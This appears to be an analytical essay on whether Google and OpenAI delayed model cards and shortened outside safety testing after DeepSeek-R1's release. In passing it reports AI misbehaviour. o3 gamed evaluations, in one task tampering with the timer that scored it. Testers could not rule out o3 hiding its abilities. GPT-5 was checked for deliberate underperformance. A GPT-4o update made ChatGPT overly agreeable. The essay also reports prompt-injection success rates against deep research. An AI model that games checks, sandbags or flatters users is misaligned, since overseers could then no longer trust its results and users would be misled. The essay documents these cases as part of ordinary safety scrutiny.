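Gemini 2.0 Flash was probably too weak to fall under the first White House commitments. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash (Feb 2025)* ranks it 11th of the 111 models Epoch was tracking when Flash was released. But according to Hassabis, Flash was better than Gemini 1.5 Pro on important benchmarks and twice as fast, so Google had still fallen short of the standard it set with Gemini 1.5.

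### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the "experimental" explanation

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, again as an experimental model, and this time claimed that it led the field. As Transformer noticed, the announcement does not contain the word "safety". The equivalent post in December had included a section on safety, and the one in February two paragraphs. Without a model card, the public had little more than these launch posts, which are marketing and a poor substitute for one.

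On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card because Google considered it an experimental release, according to the timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* by the campaign group PauseAI. TechCrunch had also asked about the pace of releases, since Gemini 2.5 Pro came only three months after Gemini 2.0 Flash. According to Techsoma, she answered that Google was still working out how best to release its models and get the most useful feedback on them.

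Getting feedback is a reasonable purpose for an early release, because outsiders find problems that a company's own staff miss, but it is a weaker reason to withhold a model card. A list of known risks is at least as useful to people who try an unfinished model as to people who buy a finished one.

The explanation was also inconsistent with Google's conduct. It could not apply to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had been generally available for two months. On 4 April, the day after TechCrunch's article, Google began charging developers for Gemini 2.5 Pro under the label "preview". This was the same version of the model under a second name, so for 12 days customers could pay for a model that had no model card. Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google was also making the model widely available to American college students.

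Doshi's account describes fairly accurately what Google had been doing since the autumn. It is less clear whether this was a policy at the time. Google's public definition of "experimental" did not mention cards, and the company seems to have stated the rule only after reporters asked about a missing card.

Taken at face value, the rule means that the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was early, because it came two months before general availability, and the card for Gemini 2.0 Flash was 69 days late. Most of the criticism in spring 2025 was therefore about 2.5 Pro, the case that the label could excuse. Critics had good reason to care more about that model, which was far more capable and clearly within the scope of Google's promises. But Flash is better evidence of whether Google's behavior changed after R1.

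### The "meager" card of 16 April

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), published on 16 April, resembles the Gemini 2.0 Flash card published the day before. Google reports the same five automated scores and says the main safety problems are that the model refuses too much and can sound "preachy". It gives no results on dangerous capabilities and does not mention outside testers. It promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities "soon" and a detailed technical report after the model became generally available.

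Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the documentation "meager" and part of "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". Kahn and Nolan report that he offered two possible explanations. Google might not have finished its safety tests before the release, or even by mid-April, or it might have finished them and adopted a policy of holding the results until it had released the model to everyone. Google replied that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate", and said it would publish a fuller report "once per model family".

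That promise is less reliable than it sounds, because Google appears to have published no technical report for the Gemini 2.0 family. In the model card for Gemini 2.0 Flash, Google said that a detailed technical report would accompany its cards. A day later it wrote that the next such report would come after the launch of the 2.5 series, and that report referred back to Gemini 1.5 for its account of outside testing. Google did describe Gemini 2.5 Pro as the next step in "the Gemini 2.0 series", so it may have thought of the two generations as one.

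Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, said that the report, published weeks after launch, was so thin that it was impossible to check whether Google was keeping its public commitments. Gülen also reports that Wildeford and Woodside criticized the card for not mentioning the Frontier Safety Framework. The copy dated 16 April does mention it, in a list of the kinds of tests Google carried out. But the critics were still right on the main point, because readers learn only that such tests exist.

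### What the longer card revealed

Google soon expanded the card. PauseAI dates one update to 28 April, 34 days after the launch, and says that update was the first to mention outside testers. The 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is 17 pages long, and about half of it covers dangerous capabilities. The May version adds short updates to existing text, so Google probably published most of that material in April.

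Google's framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds protections. It also sets lower alert thresholds. If a model stays below an alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the corresponding critical level.

| Area | Main results for the version of 25 March |
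|---|---|
| Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear threats | More detailed and accurate answers than Gemini 2.0, but the model did not consistently get past the main obstacles |
| Cybersecurity | Solved 6 of 8 easy, 11 of 28 medium and 4 of 12 hard challenges in a new set of tests; reached an alert threshold |
| AI research | Sometimes beat a good human-written solution, though not on average |
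| Deceiving or evading its overseers | Passed 2 of 5 tests of stealth and 2 of 11 tests of awareness of its own situation |

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached no critical level, but it did reach the alert threshold for helping people carry out major cyberattacks. Google thought a version released within the next few months might reach the critical level. In response, it planned more frequent tests and sped up its work on protections. The public had been using the model for at least a month before Google disclosed this finding, the most important one about the model's safety.

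The longer card also gives some support to Bankston's first explanation. Google writes that its tests of Gemini 2.0 "gave us confidence" that Gemini 2.5 would not reach a critical level. It would have had little need to rely on an older model if it had finished testing the new one before the launch. Google said in the April card that its tests took place "prior to release", but left those words out of the May version. In early April, a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the tests before release included development tests and checks by staff outside the model team, but did not mention the framework's tests for dangerous capabilities.

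The most natural reading is that Google approved the release partly based on Gemini 2.0's results and completed at least some tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro afterwards. The evidence does not prove that Google released the model before testing it for catastrophic risks, and the change of three words may be routine editing. Google's framework would allow a release before testing, because it calls for tests at regular intervals and after exceptional jumps in capability, not before every launch. As predicted from Gemini 2.0, the new model reached no critical level, but Google did not foresee the cyber alert, or at least did not disclose it beforehand.

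The longer model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro includes some results from dangerous capability tests of Gemini 2.0, as a comparison. Google had therefore tested Gemini 2.0 too, but had not published the results at the time. Between June 2024 and late April 2025, the company published no such results for any model. More than half of that gap of about ten months came before R1's release.

The ordinary safety scores also changed between versions of the card. In April Google reported that violations involving images were 4.2 percentage points lower than with Gemini 1.5 Pro. In May it reported an improvement of only 0.8 points for the same version of the model. The gain in following instructions safely shrank from 12.6 points to 4.3, while the improvement on text roughly doubled, from 3.6 points to 7.0. Google says that it had improved its tests and that readers should not compare the two sets of figures.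 The explanation is fair, but it means the few numbers in the "meager" card were not very informative either.

### The complaint from British lawmakers

Google published its full technical report in late June, shortly after Gemini 2.5 Pro became generally available on 17 June. *Gemini 2.5* states that outside groups tested a version from 6 May, not the final one, and did not test the Flash models. The mismatch between the tested and final versions resembles the one in OpenAI's o1 card, although Google disclosed its own plainly.

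In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the signatories objected to the delay, the thin first model card and Google's refusal to confirm whether government testers had taken part. Google answered that it was keeping its commitments and that its models undergo checks by the UK AI Security Institute and others, with Gemini 2.5 "no exception". Google gave no date for these checks, and the institute had received no access before the launch.

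The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can first use a model. This was the most useful demand in the letter, because it would stop a company from postponing its report by calling the release something else. The lawmakers also asked for a fixed timetable for reports and the names of the outside testers.

### Which parts continued and which got worse

Google's launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card in March followed its existing practice. It had been opening experimental models to everyone since August 2024, including some that led public rankings, and had launched Gemini 2.0 Flash in the same way before R1, so the March launch was predictable. The delay between first public use and first card even shortened, from 125 days for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 22 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

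But the same omission did more harm in March than in December, whether or not Google's standards had changed. Google called the March model its most capable, and the model soon set off one of the company's own alerts.

The best evidence that Google's reporting got worse after Gemini 1.5 comes from its generally available models. An updated technical report was available when Google added Gemini 1.5 Pro to its products in May 2024. But when Google made Gemini 2.0 Flash generally available in February 2025, it had published no report or model card for it, and it did not publish a short card until 69 days later. Google could not excuse this delay by calling the model experimental, because it had already released the model for general use. The entire delay came after the release of DeepSeek-R1.

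R1 did not necessarily cause the February lapse. Google had announced the schedule in December without saying that a model card would accompany the finished product. It may never have intended to publish one in January, in which case the February lapse was a continuation of the December one. Or it may have had a card ready and set it aside once R1 had raised the pressure. Both explanations fit the public dates, and only Google's internal plans could show which is right. The first needs fewer assumptions, since Google would not have had to change its mind in the sixteen days between R1 and the release.

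Google's model cards for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro all date from 10 to 16 April, just after the critical articles in Transformer, TechCrunch and Fortune. Google had told Fortune on 2 April that documentation was coming, so it may already have been working on the cards. But Gemini 2.0 Flash had gone without one for almost four months, and publicity is the most likely reason Google published it when it did.

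Google opened a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash on 17 April, again without a card, and told reporters that one was "coming soon". Google had earlier thought that the card for a preview could wait, but by the end of the year it had changed its practice. It released Gemini 3 Pro as a preview on 18 November 2025, and Google DeepMind's list gives the same date for the card. The previews of Gemini 3 Flash in December and Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 follow the same pattern.

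## How long outside testers had, from GPT-4 to GPT-5

On 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times alleged in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. If the cut came after R1, it would be better evidence of a break from earlier practice than a late system card, because a company can rush its tests and still publish its report on time.

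Eight people familiar with the matter told the paper that OpenAI's staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" to evaluate new models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. Testers had six months with GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers now had less than a week.

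Windows Central quotes a person involved in testing o3 as saying, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important." One source also said that testers found dangerous abilities in GPT-4 two months into testing. This is the most worrying detail in the story, because a week of testing would have missed them. The GPT-4 finding may overstate the problem for later models, though, because testers in 2022 had to invent many of their methods, while those in 2025 could start with ready-made tests.

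OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of Safety Systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, The Decoder reports in *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Automation is a fair answer for tests that a computer can score. In its *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI says it ran automated catastrophic-risk tests throughout training and a final round on the version it launched, which it had not done for o1. But automation helps little with studies that use human experts, or with outside testing, because outside testers bring their own tests and have to adapt them to each new model.

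The sources had two further complaints. OpenAI had promised to fine-tune its models for some tests, training them further on specialized data to see how much they could help a determined attacker with, for example, a biological weapon. According to the article, it had done this only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee also called it bad practice to test checkpoints instead of finished models, as OpenAI had done with o1. OpenAI answered that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that no agreed standard required fine-tuning.

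The article attributed the rush to competition. The Decoder and City AM both name the rivals as Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, all American. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) and Windows Central mention DeepSeek, but both seem to have added it themselves. Their readers could easily have concluded that OpenAI's testers blamed a Chinese competitor. The person testing o3 gave a simpler reason, that demand for the technology had grown and OpenAI wanted it out faster.

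### METR's time with each model

The newspaper compared the spring of 2025 with a model from two years earlier, so its figures do not show when testing periods shrank from months to days. The time METR had with the models in between gives a partial answer. Michael Chen lists these periods in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a post on the blog miclchen. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, researched the list, and Chen spot-checked it and advises readers to consult the originals. OpenAI's system cards confirm the figures for GPT-4.5 and o3, while the dates for o1-preview, o1-mini and GPT-5 come from Chen's quotations from METR's reports.

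| Model | Released | METR's time with it before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | None before the text version came out |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 6 days (3 to 9 September) |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 12 days (28 August to 9 September) |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | None that Michael Chen lists |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
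| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Three weeks of testing, with access from 10 July |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | Two weeks |

METR had less than a week with o1-preview, four months before R1, so such short access did not begin with the race against DeepSeek.

METR had seven days with GPT-4.5, practically the same as the six it had with o1-preview (seven if one counts both the first day and the last). It then had at least twice as long with o3 and longer still with GPT-5, so its testing periods did not simply shrink after R1. OpenAI's decision to give METR more time with o3 cannot have been a response to the Financial Times, because fifteen days of work before the launch must have begun by about 1 April.

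Having only a week for outside testing was also less of a problem for GPT-4.5 than for o1-preview. OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as "not a frontier model", and it scored below o1 on most of the company's catastrophic-risk tests. o1-preview was a new kind of model, and nobody outside the company had measured its abilities before.

The biggest gap in the series is METR's testing time with the full o1, the last major model it tested for OpenAI before R1. Press coverage of o3's launch reported that METR had less time with o3 than with o1. If so, METR had more than two weeks with o1, and testing time would have risen in December 2024 and fallen again in February, just after R1. Outside red-teaming of o1 began in October, so METR could in principle have had up to two months.

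If testers had a long period with o1, the case for a break in early 2025 would be much stronger. That would not show that the decline lasted, because the three or four weeks they had with GPT-5 might still equal or exceed their time with o1. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, by METR, dates METR's own report on o1 to 31 January 2025, eight weeks after the launch, so METR kept working on its findings well after OpenAI had published a summary of them.

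### Why the periods are hard to compare

Some of the differences come from how people count days. OpenAI's 15 days and METR's three weeks for o3 may describe the same period, since 15 working days make three weeks. Counted that way, METR had five working days with o1-preview, because a weekend fell in the middle, and 15 with o3.

Testers can also have access to a model for longer than they spend testing it. METR got its first version of GPT-5 four weeks before the release, gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August, and describes the evaluation as taking three weeks. It stopped working on o1-preview three days before the launch. METR says it received GPT-4.5 a week before the release, and it probably needed part of that week to write up its findings.

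Comparing one tester's length of access with the period for all testers is more misleading. OpenAI says in the o1-preview system card that its red-teamers had various versions of the model from early August to mid-September 2024. Outsiders could therefore truthfully be said to have had either six days with o1-preview, counting one tester, or about six weeks, counting all of them.

The six months for GPT-4 are probably closer to the second kind of figure. OpenAI started recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before the launch, but Michael Chen found no statement of how long any of them had access. Some may have spent months with GPT-4 and others an afternoon. The fall from "months" to "days" is therefore partly a change in what people were counting, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A tester with six days in September 2024 could not have made a discovery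 two months in.

METR had longer to test o3, but OpenAI says in the system card that METR evaluated "earlier checkpoints". OpenAI also says that it gave outside testers both early checkpoints and the final candidates for launch. A company can lengthen a test by handing over the model sooner, when it is less finished. METR's checkpoint of GPT-4.5 was also an earlier one, so the two periods are alike in that respect.

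Nobody has published how long some other testers had. Apollo Research tested o3 for scheming, and Pattern Labs, a security company, tested its hacking skills. The American and British government institutes also had early access. OpenAI describes some of this work in detail in the o3 card but gives no duration for any of it. The series above covers only one organization's dealings with OpenAI.

Testers are not free to publish the missing figures themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts, which require testers to get written approval before they publish anything about a model that is not yet public. OpenAI says it reviews their reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR (2026) opened its June report on a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review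 and approve the text. Because OpenAI has a say in whether a figure appears, a missing one is hard to interpret. These restrictions don't prove that OpenAI hid short testing periods, and the company did let METR publish some unflattering ones.

A count of days also misses some cuts in testing. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI chose not to organize new human red-teaming. It reused two sets of attacks that red-teamers had produced for o3-mini and Deep Research, judging them still hard enough to be informative. They were hard, since GPT-4.5 gave safe answers to only 51% of the first set and 46% of the second. But old attacks cannot reveal a weakness peculiar to the new model, and OpenAI made this decision in the first weeks after R1, which makes it better evidence of a decline than METR's seven days. Any decline was short, because OpenAI brought human red-teamers back for o3 to look for problems with images.

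### What a tester can do in a week

METR's results for o1-preview show why testing time matters. METR found that the model did not outperform the best public models it had tested, but "could not confidently upper-bound" its abilities. A small amount of work on the software around the model had raised its performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. With another week, METR might have fixed them and seen higher scores, or confirmed that the original scores had not understated the model's abilities.

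METR attempted less with GPT-4.5, running what the card calls "quick experiments" with software it had tuned for o1. It found that GPT-4.5's abilities were between those of GPT-4o and o1. OpenAI also shared some of its internal results, and METR's figures seemed in line with them. METR thought that checking a developer's own results was a promising use of limited time. However, this approach makes the tester rely more on the company it is supposed to check.

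METR had time for more original work on o3. It found the model cheating in about 1% of its attempts at tasks. In one task, which was to make a piece of software run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by altering the timer to record an implausibly short time. METR did not think that o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk, but it could not rule out that the model was hiding some of its abilities, because detecting this would probably require looking at the model's internal reasoning. METR complained in its own report, as quoted by Michael Chen, that it had done the work "over only three weeks".

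OpenAI gave METR that kind of access for GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the group used AI to review the model's reasoning and concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI filled in a checklist about things that could make the test results misleading. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* reports that Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said the increased access, along with better methods, had made the evaluation more meaningful than earlier ones and that OpenAI deserved "a bunch of credit".

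METR's position had improved a good deal by August 2025. The extra week or so of testing was probably the smaller part of the improvement, because even with fifteen more days to test o3, METR would not have seen the reasoning it needed to see.

Even so, GPT-5 only just met the standard that European officials set that summer. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI says at least 20 business days are appropriate for most testing methods and serious risks. METR had access to GPT-5 for exactly 20, from 10 July to the day before the launch, and used about three-quarters of them. Every earlier period in the table was shorter than 20 business days.

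Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that testers with more time can design methods for the particular model, fix faults in their software and rerun tests that give odd results. This makes them less likely to miss a dangerous ability or report one that isn't there. A longer period also requires the company to assign staff to the testers and may delay its release. The paper found that outside testers still typically got days rather than weeks.

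Anthropic, which has a better reputation for safety than OpenAI, also gave outside testers little time. METR had about a week with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, and the UK institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because developing the experiments it needed would have taken too long. Brundage and colleagues also write that outsiders rarely get a model more than a few weeks before launch. These cases all come after R1, so they don't show whether Anthropic gave testers more time before then. But they suggest that a week was common across the industry rather than a sign of unusual haste at OpenAI.

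METR doubts that more days of testing before a launch would be enough. When o3 came out, METR said that testing a model's abilities before release "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself", as The Decoder reported. It also wants outsiders to test models during development. A company that has no time for outside testers in the last month before a launch could let them start three months earlier, if it were willing to show them unfinished work.

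### The time OpenAI's own staff had

These figures can't confirm or refute what the Financial Times' sources said about testing inside OpenAI. Some of the eight sources described the work of employees, who run most of the tests behind the risk ratings. OpenAI could have given METR more time and its own testers less, so employees could still have been rushed even though METR had fifteen days with o3. METR worked on earlier checkpoints, whereas employees also had to test the final candidates, which existed only shortly before the launch.

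The best comparison for o3 is GPT-4o, whose tests were rushed in May 2024. "Just days" would describe the testing of either model. If the eight people were right, OpenAI had still not kept its promise to allow more time as of April 2025, but their accounts do not show that testing had become shorter than it was for GPT-4o. It is also unclear whether their "days" cover all the tests on a model or only a final round, which is probably all that the week for GPT-4o covered.

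Eight sources are a lot for a story of this kind, and OpenAI defended the shorter schedule instead of denying it, so testing in spring 2025 was very likely much faster than for GPT-4. The sources' account would also fit a cut made mostly in 2023 or 2024, and the evidence from GPT-4o and o1-preview suggests that OpenAI did make most of it then. Finding out whether testing time fell further after R1 would require the start and end dates of the tests for o1 and o3.

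## OpenAI's launches counted before and after DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI keeps its internal testing schedules mostly private, but the dates of its launches and system cards are public. Between May 2024 and June 2025, the company made eleven significant launches of text models. It published a card on launch day for two of the five before R1 and three of the six after it. By this measure, OpenAI's record did not get worse. But eleven launches are too few to prove much, and the totals don't show that OpenAI did something new with GPT-4.1 when it openly declined to write a card.

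### Deep research: a card after 23 days

OpenAI launched deep research on 2 February 2025, thirteen days after R1. The tool searches the web for up to half an hour and then writes a report. It ran on an early version of o3, which OpenAI did not release separately until April, so deep research gave the public its first access to any form of o3. It answered 26.6% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 3,000 expert-level problems, compared with 9.1% for o1. That comparison favors deep research because it could browse the web and run code during the test.

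The original text of OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) gave no safety results. OpenAI said it would conduct "even more rigorous testing" in the coming weeks and expected to extend access in about a month if the safety checks went well. Miles Brundage complained that this was very vague, because it left open whether OpenAI had done any red-teaming yet. A day later OpenAI added a paragraph saying that it had run its catastrophic-risk tests and rated the model medium risk overall. It promised a card "when we widen access to Plus users", who paid $20 a month instead of the $200 for ChatGPT Pro.

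OpenAI kept this promise. It published the card on 25 February, the same day that it began giving Plus users access, according to Willison.

Mowshowitz (2025) reports in *We're in Deep Research* that OpenAI thought it had to share safety information once a new model reached Free or Plus users, or developers through its API (the interface for building a model into other software). OpenAI did not think a release to Pro subscribers alone required this. Mowshowitz disagreed because anyone could pay the $200 for Pro, but he had some sympathy for the view that a slow tool with a limit on queries was mostly harmless.

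OpenAI had a better case for waiting with deep research than with GPT-4o. Pro subscribers got 100 deep research queries a month, whereas OpenAI started rolling out the text version of GPT-4o to free users on launch day. According to the deep research card, OpenAI also used the interval for "further human probing and automated testing". But neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul ones make an exception for products offered through expensive subscriptions.

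OpenAI also disclosed in the card that it had rated deep research medium in all four risk categories, including cybersecurity, where it had rated GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini low. The paragraph of 3 February had given only the overall rating, so Pro subscribers used the tool for three weeks before the public learned of the higher cybersecurity rating.

OpenAI also described risks specific to a model that reads the web. One outside tester used deep research to find the social media and communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence. Another risk is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the model follows them. In OpenAI's tests with images, one type of attack succeeded 18.5% of the time on a version without the added protections and 2.6% of the time on the launched version. These results would have been useful to the first subscribers,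 who were already using the tool to read unfamiliar websites.

### GPT-4.5: a prompt card and a deleted sentence

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February and published its system card slightly before the launch announcement. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, an essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, notes that the card was the first material the public saw. Readers noticed that OpenAI called GPT-4.5 "not a frontier model" in the card. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, reports that the company deleted the line within hours, "for reasons unclear".

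A frontier model is one of the most advanced available, but people disagree about how to measure that. OpenAI went by ability, arguing in the original card that GPT-4.5 added no frontier capabilities beyond those of the company's reasoning models, which beat it on most of the catastrophic-risk tests. Lambert called GPT-4.5 a frontier model because of its size, pointing out that it was the biggest model the general public had ever been able to test.

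Both descriptions seem accurate. OpenAI may have made the deletion for marketing reasons, since it was charging developers 15 to 30 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o and would hardly want to introduce it as second-rate. That is a guess, and OpenAI may have just decided that the term was confusing.

In February, the label did not affect whether OpenAI published a card. The company still tested the model under the Preparedness Framework and rated its overall risk medium.

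### GPT-4.1: no card at all

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 for developers only on 14 April, with two smaller versions called mini and nano. Some developers had already used the model, which Willison reports had been available for two weeks under the codename Quasar on OpenRouter, a service offering models from many companies. When TechCrunch asked about the missing system card, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get a separate one.

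The best defense of this decision is that GPT-4.1 probably stayed below the High threshold, since o3 did. OpenAI released o3 two days later with a full card and recommended it for the hardest problems. It later presented GPT-4.1 as an option for "simpler, everyday coding needs".

According to the encyclopedia entry *GPT 4.1*, Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had done too little safety testing and wrote that he "hate[s] the precedent this sets". The entry also says that two research teams, one led by Owain Evans of Oxford University and the other at the security start-up SplxAI, each found evidence that GPT-4.1 could be more misaligned than GPT-4o, meaning more prone to behave in ways its developers did not intend. The card for a stronger model would not reveal this kind of problem, because it depends on each model's training as well as its capabilities.

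GPT-4.1 scored 21.4 points higher than GPT-4o on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*. In January, OpenAI had rated o3-mini medium for autonomy mainly because of its performance on the same test. Readers could have learned from a system card whether GPT-4.1 had earned that rating too. A medium rating would have shown that the ability was spreading to cheaper models that do not reason at length.

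OpenAI's explanation is also hard to reconcile with what it did in February. Its rule then depended on who could use a model, and API access was enough to require safety information. GPT-4.1 was available through the API from the first day, so that rule would have covered it. In April the rule depended on how advanced the model was, and GPT-4.5 would not have needed its system card under the April rule.

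On 14 May OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying users and GPT-4.1 mini for all users. The company says in its *Model Release Notes* that both had gone through "standard safety evaluations" and that the detailed results were in its Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page it launched the same day. The hub was better than nothing, but Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* points out that OpenAI runs the tests and chooses what to share. OpenAI called the hub a "snapshot" and referred readers to its system cards for more detail, but GPT-4.1 had no system card.

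### Every launch from GPT-4o to o3-pro

The table below includes new text models and the pro versions that OpenAI sold separately. It leaves out image, voice and video tools, updates to existing models, and two agents, Operator and Codex. It does include deep research, because that was the first public use of o3. "On time" means only that OpenAI published a card on launch day, regardless of the card's quality.

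| Launch | Launch date | Card date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | Late by 87 days |
| GPT-4o mini | 18 July 2024 | None of its own | Absent |
| o1-preview and o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | On time |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 5 December 2024 | On time |
| o1 pro | 5 December 2024 | None | Absent |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | **20 January 2025** | | |
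| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | 31 January 2025 | On time |
| Deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | Late by 23 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 | On time |
| GPT-4.1, mini and nano | 14 April 2025 | None | Absent |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | On time |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | None of its own | Absent |

OpenAI's archive is not fully reliable for dates. It lists the o3 and o4-mini card as published on 1 March 2024, more than a year before those models came out. Its copy of the deep research card, dated February 2025, contains a table of risk thresholds from a version of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI did not publish until April.

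Before R1, OpenAI published its card on time for 2 of 5 launches, published one late, and published none for the other two. After R1, it published on time for 3 of 6 launches, and again one card was late and two launches had none. The share of launches with a lapse fell from 60% to 50%.

That small improvement depends on debatable choices about how to count certain launches. GPT-4o mini was a smaller, cheaper model that came out three weeks before the GPT-4o card, and a generous reader could treat that card as covering both. The pro versions of o1 and o3 used the same underlying models as the standard versions. GPT-4.1 was available only through the API for its first month.

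| Way of counting | On time before R1 | On time after R1 |
|---|---|---|
| As in the table above | 2 of 5 (40%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Leave out GPT-4o mini | 2 of 4 (50%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Leave out the pro versions | 2 of 4 (50%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Treat the o1 and o3 cards as covering the pro versions | 3 of 5 (60%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Leave out GPT-4o mini and the pro versions | 2 of 3 (67%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
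| Leave out GPT-4.1 as an API-only launch | 2 of 5 (40%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Count o1-pro's API release in March 2025 as a launch | 2 of 5 (40%) | 3 of 7 (43%) |
| Count every model separately | 3 of 6 (50%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| Count o1 as a lapse, because OpenAI ran its risk tests on an earlier version | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |

The later period looks worse under only two of these nine methods, by six or seven percentage points. One of the two leaves out both GPT-4o mini and the pro versions. It is among the more sensible ways to count, because it concentrates on new models rather than cheaper or slower editions of existing ones. But it leaves only three launches before R1, so one different decision would move the earlier figure by 33 points.

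OpenAI published safety documents for its agents Operator and Codex when it launched them in January and May 2025. Including both would raise the later figure from 3 of 6 to 5 of 8, or 63%.

### How little eleven launches can prove

If R1 changed nothing and the five on-time cards were scattered at random among the eleven launches, there would be 462 possible arrangements. In 200 of them, or 43%, exactly two of the five cards land in the earlier period, as happened. No other split is as likely, so the count gives no reason to think that OpenAI became more or less punctual.

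The record also gives no strong reason to rule out a change, because a moderate decline would be nearly impossible to detect in so few launches. Even a much sharper drop, with cards on time for all five launches before R1 and only two of the six afterwards, could arise by chance. If seven on-time cards were distributed at random among the 11 launches, all five early launches would get one in 15 of the 330 possible arrangements, or about 5% of the time.

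The launches are also not independent of one another, most obviously the pro versions, which makes the evidence weaker still.

The count also treats all late cards alike, which is unfair to the later period because deep research's card was delayed much less than GPT-4o's. But the later period looks worse among launches with no card. o3-pro closely resembles o1 pro, but GPT-4.1 was a more important omission than GPT-4o mini because GPT-4.1 was a new model that did much better than GPT-4o at coding.

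The periods differ much more clearly in how quickly OpenAI released models. The first period, from the launch of GPT-4o to R1, lasted 252 days, and the second, from R1 to the launch of o3-pro, lasted 141. OpenAI went from one launch every 50 days to one every 24. Each period had three lapses, so lapses went from one every 84 days to one every 47.

This may explain much of the impression that OpenAI's standards collapsed in 2025. Someone following the news would have seen lapses almost twice as often, even though the share of launches with a lapse had fallen slightly. More frequent lapses are worse for the public, since each one leaves people using a model without a safety report. But they are not evidence that OpenAI had become less likely to document any given model.

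### Updates to GPT-4o

Counting only launches misses many changes to the models people were using. In its release notes, OpenAI lists three general updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT between August 2024 and R1, and three more between R1 and the end of April 2025, but mentions no system card for any of them. Including all six would lower the on-time share to 2 of 8 (25%) before R1 and 3 of 9 (33%) after it.

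A card for each update may be justified. The last of the six, on 25 April 2025, made ChatGPT agree with its users so readily that OpenAI withdrew the update four days later. OpenAI now covers some updates of this kind in addenda to its cards, including one to GPT-6 Luna in October 2026.

### What was new about the "frontier" exemption

OpenAI had used similar language before R1. On 12 August 2024, four days after publishing the GPT-4o card, it announced an update to the model and added, "It's not a new frontier-class model." It was telling users not to expect much from the update, and it admitted that it could not yet say exactly how the answers had changed. In February 2025 it used the word "frontier" in describing GPT-4.5, which did get a card.

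GPT-4.1 was the first launch in this count for which OpenAI gave the label as a reason to publish no card. In 2024 it had at least promised a card for GPT-4o, and it had not explained why o1 pro lacked one. Announcing that GPT-4.1 would not get a card was arguably more honest than silence, because outsiders could dispute the reason.

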